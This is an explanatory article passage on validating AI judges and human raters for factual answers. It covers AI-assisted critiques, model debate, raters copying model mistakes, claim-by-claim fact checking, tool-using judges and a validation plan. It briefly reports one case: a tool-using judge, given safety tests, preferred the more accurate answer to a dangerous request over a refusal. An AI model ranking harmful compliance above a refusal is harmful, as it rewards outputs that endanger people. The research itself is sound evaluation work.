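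People therefore improved on the model mainly by removing some of its false alarms, not by finding bugs it had missed. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often another rater preferred the critique written with CriticGPT, not how many more bugs were caught. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects such preferences.

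Critiques also exposed flaws in existing human ratings. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly on subjects other than code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented. But the comparison suggests that a second rater without help isn't a strong safeguard.

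The least encouraging result comes from the experiment most like a preference vote with a known correct answer, where critiques did not significantly improve contractors' choices. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, along with critiques of both, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version.

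Since then, OpenAI has put a more capable code reviewer into regular use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, and found that this led to more serious problems caught and fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs so that developers would trust the comments it did make. Their rule for deciding whether to show a comment can be written as

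value = p × benefit − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability that the comment is correct. With invented costs, if a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment is worth showing when p is above 37.5%. If a false alarm costs 60 minutes, p has to be above 58%. For someone rating answers, a false alarm can be especially costly, because a rater who believes it may reject the correct answer.

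Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since people may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

A single model can be persuasive whether or not it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had models argue with people for true and false claims. The models were equally persuasive for both when people were unsure of their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people already confident in the truth, but those people least need help. Confidence was also not a reliable guide to accuracy, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In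 one experiment, arguing for the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders.

Debate is meant to counter this by having an opponent argue against the false claim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues assigned two models different answers to the same question. The models argued over several rounds, and a judge chose between the answers. The researchers also swapped the two sides to cancel out any effect of position. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

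The questions were about stories the judges hadn't read, so even a biased debater could tell them something new. According to Jain and colleagues' review of this and similar studies, debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. Debate may therefore be more useful to raters who have no time to read a long document than to those who can already see all the evidence.

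In fact-checking, showing raters arguments for both sides of a claim has so far reduced over-reliance on the AI, but it has not made raters more accurate than showing them sources does. When Si and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's single explanation with arguments for both sides, raters' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. Some of the false arguments were convincing. For example, one claim wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins, and ChatGPT's argument for it repeated the ranking as if Wikipedia had confirmed it.

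Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing fact-checks by the same AI. Accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help, but the difference could be due to chance. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. In both experiments, each side argued only once and could not reply to the other, and the DeepMind model had no training in arguing both sides. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that a debate between models trained for it would not help raters.

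### When raters adopt the model's bias

Newer studies suggest that some forms of help can still do harm with recent models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. The average gain across all the questions was about 10 points. Showing two answers therefore seems to have helped without making people worse on the questions the model got wrong. Yet people who saw model outputs still adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. The questions may have been so hard that many people would have made the same mistakes without help.

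*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which raters adopted models' preferences in style after reading their comments. A user had preferred answer A to answer B, and three raters without help also chose A. Three others read model comments that praised B for "a thoughtful concluding paragraph" and described A's closing questions as out of place, and all three chose B. In another case, three raters saw reasons for both possible answers to a yes-or-no question about a trade, and all three gave the wrong answer, while three raters without help gave the right one. Both cases were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often help has these effects.

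This matters a great deal when the labels are supposed to test a model judge. The DeepMind results make it possible to estimate how much. Suppose the AI that helped the raters is also the judge under test. On the 280 uncertain sentences, its accuracy is 60.5% whatever the raters see. Raters agree with it when both are right or both are wrong, so without its help their agreement rate is

0.605 × 0.713 + 0.395 × 0.385 = 58%

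where 0.385 is the share of raters who make the same mistake when the AI is wrong. Doing the same for the other conditions gives:

| Raters saw | Raters' accuracy | Their agreement with the AI | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67% | 58% | 60.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 62% | 60.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 74% | 60.5% |

When raters see the AI's full output, their agreement with it rises by about 16 points, although the AI is no more accurate. The raters' own accuracy improves by less than three points, so most of the extra agreement comes from copying the AI, including its mistakes. When raters see only the quotations, they are more accurate and their agreement with the AI rises by only 4 points.

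A developer can avoid the most direct form of this problem by using a different model to help the raters, although two models may share some of the same faults. Having some people rate the same answers without assistance also helps. If a judge agrees much more with the assisted raters than with the unassisted ones, the developer should check the disputed answers against sources before taking this as evidence that the assisted labels are better.

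Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by planting errors in the AI's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos without help and then again with AI scores shown. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI scores by at least two points, choosing only errors that the experts could detect by watching the video. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores but not that some were deliberately wrong. This design lets researchers count how many false scores raters accept and how many correct ones they reject. A developer could do the same by planting a few false critiques or misleading quotations in each batch of answers, then correcting the affected labels.

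## Can the rating task be redesigned so that accuracy counts?

Sources and critiques change what raters know. Developers can also change the task itself by changing the questions they ask, how they prioritize the criteria, whom they hire as raters, and how much of a response each rater judges at a time. Most of these changes give more weight to the errors raters notice. Only checking each claim separately and choosing better raters are likely to help raters notice many more errors.

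### Asking about correctness first

The simplest change is to ask about correctness separately from overall quality. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) had three Upwork freelancers answer separate questions about each summary's factuality, language and overall quality. A rating took 10 to 20 minutes and cost about $8. The study didn't test whether the separate questions made raters more accurate. They may not have, since Wu and Aji's crowd raters barely penalised major errors even when asked only about accuracy. Raters also tend to let one impression affect their ratings on every criterion, so using different people to rate correctness and overall quality is safer, though it costs roughly twice as much.

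A stricter rule ranks the criteria, so that style decides only between equally correct answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in an annotation protocol from August 2026 to check the automatic scoring of a benchmark on misleading hints. Raters with at least a bachelor's degree in a technical or scientific field saw a question, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They compared correctness and resistance to the hint first, and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. They could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge", and they recorded how confident they were.

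Across 1,500 pairs, the raters called a tie 36.5% of the time and chose the last option 8.3% of the time. Their verdicts matched the automatic scores on 94.9% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.92. But the raters could see the reference answer, and no comparison group voted without the ranking, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with an accurate answer and a false one with better style, and notice the error in 40 pairs. In an ordinary preference vote, they might forgive the error in 15 of those 40, so the accurate answer would win 25 times. If they must rank accuracy above style, it would win all 40. In the other 60 pairs, both answers look equally correct to them, so they would decide by style and the false answer would win.

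Letting raters answer "cannot judge" helps with those 60 pairs, provided they admit they haven't verified the answers. If they choose it for 45 of the 60, the accurate answer wins 40 of the 55 decided pairs, or 73%. The option is easy to add, but someone with more time or knowledge then has to check the 45 pairs. If the developer drops those pairs instead, only the easier ones remain and any judge will look better than it is.

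For validating a judge, it would also be better to split the last option used by Sun and colleagues into "both bad" and "cannot judge", because the first is a verdict on the answers that a good judge should also reach, while the second means the label is missing.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

If style distracts raters, a developer can remove the differences before anyone votes:

1. A model lists the claims in each answer.
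2. It rewrites both answers to the same length, layout and tone, without adding, dropping or correcting any claim.
3. A second model or a person compares each rewritten answer with the original list.
4. One group of raters judges the correctness of the rewritten answers.
5. Another group says which of the originals it prefers.

The rewriting takes a few model calls per pair, and the comparison in step 3 probably takes more, because it has to catch cases where a model asked to rephrase a wrong date may have corrected it. Tone is also hard to separate from content. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932" make different claims, and if the date is wrong, a rewrite that drops "probably" makes the answer more wrong.

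No one seems to have published a test of whether such rewriting makes raters more accurate. The closest evidence is in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 factual questions twice in much the same style, then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer from each pair. In one pair, both answers describe the Leaning Tower of Pisa in the same even tone, but one gives it nine storeys and the other eight.

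Three non-expert raters judged every pair. On average, they called a tie 18% of the time, and when they picked a winner, they picked the accurate answer 76.8% of the time. About 63% of all verdicts were therefore correct and 19% were wrong. So raters still miss many errors when the answers don't differ in style. The experiment didn't vary style, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse with answers in different styles.

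### Checking one claim at a time

A rater who must judge every claim can't skip the dull ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated claim-by-claim checking in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers on 38 topics, and built the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) to check the answers.

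Suppose a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions *The Devil's Advocate* and adds that Taylor Hackford directed the film. SAFE checks the answer in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts, one of which is "Taylor Hackford directed the film".
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, here by naming the film.
3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the question.
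4. It writes a Google query and reads the results, five times per fact by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

Wei and colleagues combine the labels in a score called F1@K. If an answer has S supported facts and N unsupported ones, and K is the number of supported facts a reader would want, then

precision = S/(S + N)

recall = S/K, but at most 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

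Suppose one answer has 20 supported facts and no errors, and another has 50 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones. With K = 20, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.91. With K = 50, the short answer drops to 0.57 and the long one stays at 0.91. The choice of K therefore determines how much length raises the score.

This matters because longer answers tend to be less reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. In a preference vote, each voter trades completeness against accuracy without saying how, whereas a developer who chooses K has to state the trade-off.

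F1@K still gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) deals with this by having raters label each claim's importance as well as its truth.

### What the disagreements say about crowd labels

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's ratings with existing human labels for 16,011 facts. According to The Decoder, the two agreed on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, the human label in 19, and neither in five.

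The human label was therefore wrong in 81 of the 100 sampled disagreements. If the sample is typical, human labels were wrong on at least 23% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.81), and on more if the raters and SAFE sometimes made the same mistake. A perfect fact-checker would then have matched at most about 77% of the human labels. SAFE matched 72%, which is close to that limit, and a checker that repeated every human mistake would have matched 100%.

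Not all of these mistakes were careless. The labels came from *FActScore* (2023), an earlier project on biographies. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes how a model split the biographies into facts, and raters then corrected the split and checked each fact against Wikipedia. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a page about Flaherty may not include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's own page does. A rater who has only the page about Flaherty will mark a true statement about the director as unsupported. Some of the labels were thus reasonable judgments of whether a particular page supported a statement, rather than whether the statement was true.

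SAFE seems to agree with people more often when the human labels are better. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check each of 786 facts from biographies, and used the majority verdict as the label. SAFE agreed with 84.5% of these labels. The facts differed from those in the first test, and the models behind SAFE probably did too, so better labels may not explain the whole increase.

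Wei and colleagues described SAFE as superhuman. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that "superhuman" may only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He is right that the test included no professional fact-checkers. But for anyone who validates a judge against crowd labels, the more important result is that the crowd labels were weak.

For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a model with web access extract claims from ChatGPT answers and grade them. People who checked the same claims agreed with 75% of the model's verdicts. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and it took this as support for using the model. But OpenAI gives no counts, and because people checked only the claims the model had extracted, the comparison couldn't reveal any claims it had missed.

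### What claim checking costs, and where it fails

The Decoder reported that SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per answer. Their method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for whatever it can't confirm there, cost $0.07 and took about 7 minutes. It matched their human labels 89.3% of the time, more often than SAFE did, but they tested it only on their own data.

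Human checking varies more. *FActScore* raters needed about 25 minutes for three biographies. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), freelancers with fact-checking experience took three to five minutes to label a paragraph of about 21 facts, and were paid $2 per paragraph. That is 9 to 14 seconds per fact, enough to compare it with a page already on the screen but hardly enough to search for the page. Two of them gave the same label to 74% to 85% of the facts, depending on which model had written the text.

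The first step, listing the claims to check, can go wrong. In *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a rival method, three people compared that method's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

"Unsupported" labels are also much less reliable than "supported" ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked claims without seeing the labels that the automatic method VERISCORE had given them. When the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

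People have a similar difficulty. For *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, expert annotators searched, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Judged against the experts' results, about 95% of the evidence that ordinary annotators gave was valid, but they found only 72% of the evidence available, so a rater who reports no evidence may have missed it.

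In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three raters label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and record the web address and passage they relied on. A verdict with evidence sensibly overrides "not enough information", so one rater who finds the right page can overrule two who didn't. This rule and a majority vote on importance settled all but 2% to 3% of the labels, and two more people discussed the rest. When new raters relabelled 50 claims, all the truth labels agreed for 94% of them. The new raters were given the original passages, so the check shows that people read a passage the same way, but not that it was the best available source.

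### Giving the judge a search engine

Model judges can use the same procedure. Findeis and colleagues built a system that decides which tools might help assess two answers, runs them, and shows the results to a model that picks the better answer. The tools are a fact-checker based on SAFE, a program that runs code, and a version of that program for arithmetic. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

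The table gives the share of pairs on which judges picked the correct answer, with a prompt that simply asks for the better text and with the longer Arena-Hard prompt:

| Pairs | Simple prompt | With tools | Arena-Hard prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 63% | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Contest programming | 31% | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 75% | 93% | 88% | 93% |

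(The judge with the simple prompt was GPT-3.5 Turbo for programming and GPT-4o for the other two.)

Tools helped most with code. Without them, the judges did worse than chance, probably because they favored GPT-4's style and GPT-4 had written the faulty programs, while the correct ones were existing reference solutions. Running the programs largely overcame this bias.

On long factual answers, how much the tools help depends on the baseline. The Arena-Hard prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%. The tools brought it to 80%, but with 100 pairs, that two-point difference could easily be chance. A better prompt also needs far fewer resources than a search for every fact.

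The results in maths were mixed. Tools helped with both prompts on RewardMATH, but they improved only some of the judges on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. On those problems, accuracy with tools stayed close to chance, at around 56%, and the Arena-Hard prompt without tools beat every version with them.

Tools can also make judgments worse. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4 judges were already above 97%, accuracy fell by up to nine points. In some safety tests, the system fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal. Switching on web search and code execution in GPT-4o without the surrounding steps brought no notable improvement. All of these judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may need less guidance.

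### Raters and criteria from the field

A rater who knows the subject may recognise an error without looking anything up. A degree is only a rough guide to who can do this, so a developer can give candidates a few answers with planted errors in the subject and hire those who find them. *FActScore* used a qualification task with individual feedback, although its effect on accuracy isn't known.

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer in a health conversation, such as a fact it should mention or advice it should avoid. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 such criteria to grade Google's AI summaries, with a median of 12 per summary. About 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid.

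To validate the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians ticked "met" in 77% of these judgments, so a judge that always ticked "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. HealthBench avoids this problem with macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two. Each score combines precision and recall by the same formula as F1@K, but here precision is the share of the judge's uses of a label that match the physicians', and recall is the share of the physicians' uses of that label that the judge matches. The judge that always ticks "met" gets 0.87 for that label and 0 for the other, an average of 0.435, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

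According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that its judges scored slightly lower against physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians scored against each other (0.728) on the 52 cases it shares with the original validation data. Two physicians who graded the Japanese version reached 0.756, with a kappa of 0.51. Physicians who grade by written criteria still disagree often, so a judge can't be expected to match all of them.

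Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences between individuals explain only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when physicians graded cases from their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could have missed a real effect. The odds of a dispute were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that its physicians often split over plausible answers that left details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit.

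With written criteria, experts do most of their work at the start, once per question. The criteria also make the judge's task easier than an open comparison. A judge can check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction even if it couldn't have identified the interaction itself. Good agreement on HealthBench therefore shows that a judge can apply expert criteria, but not that it would detect a false statement the criteria don't cover.

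### A small validation plan

Suppose a developer needs a judge for factual answers of about 150 words. A plan with 400 pairs could look like this:

| Pairs | How to make them | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One model writes both answers; the false one gets the longer, more confident style | Researchers plant one important error |
| 100 | The same, but the accurate answer gets that style | Researchers plant one important error |
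| 200 | Different models answer real users' questions | Two raters who know the subject check every claim |

In the planted pairs, the researchers first check that both answers are correct, then that the restyling hasn't changed any claims. The other 200 pairs contain natural errors, which are needed because planted ones may be easier to find. For these pairs, the raters may see search results but no model's verdict. They record a source for every label, mark which claims are important, and can say that they couldn't find out. A third rater settles disputes. The answer with fewer important errors counts as correct, and ties go into a separate group.

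Five crowd raters, told only to pick the better answer, also vote on each of the 400 pairs. Their votes show which errors fool people and are not used to determine which answer is correct.

Two people working at the pace of the *FActScore* raters would need about 111 hours to check the 400 answers in the natural pairs. If planting and checking an error takes 15 minutes and a vote takes two minutes, the planted pairs add 50 hours and the votes add 67. The total is about 228 hours, not counting the third rater's time.

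The judge sees every pair in both orders. The developer then publishes:

- its accuracy on each group of planted pairs, with margins of error
- its accuracy on the natural pairs, and how many of them were equal or undecided
- its accuracy where most voters chose the correct answer, and where most chose the wrong one
- how often the two expert raters agreed
- the error rate of the labels, estimated by having new raters check 50 natural pairs from scratch
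- if the judge comes from the same developer as one of the models it grades, the results of a second judge from elsewhere, as *JHealthBench-L* does

Accuracy should be reported separately for the two groups of planted pairs. One judge might be right on 62% of pairs when the false answer has the richer style and 90% when the accurate answer does, while another scores 75% and 77%. Both average 76%, but the first would tend to favour whichever model writes in the richer style. With 100 pairs in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 11 to 12 points, so the first judge's 28-point gap is clear, while the second's two-point gap could easily be chance.

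The label error rate is needed to interpret the accuracy figures. If a judge is right with probability a, the labels are wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A judge that is right 90% of the time would score 86% against labels with a 5% error rate, but only 72% against labels with the 23% error rate estimated from SAFE's disagreements.
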